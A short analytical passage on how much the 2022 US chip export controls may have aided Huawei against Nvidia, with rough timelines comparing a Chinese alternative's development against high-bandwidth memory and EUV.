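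It is unclear how much the US export controls of October 2022 contributed to Huawei's growth. China was already trying to replace foreign chips before then, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. But the controls plausibly gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and their orders pay for its next generation of chips.

The answer also depends on the date. By 2030, a Chinese alternative would have had only eight years of added incentive, barely longer than high-bandwidth memory took to go from development to a product. By 2046, it would have had 24 years, enough for most of the technologies that eventually succeeded but less than the 33 that EUV took.
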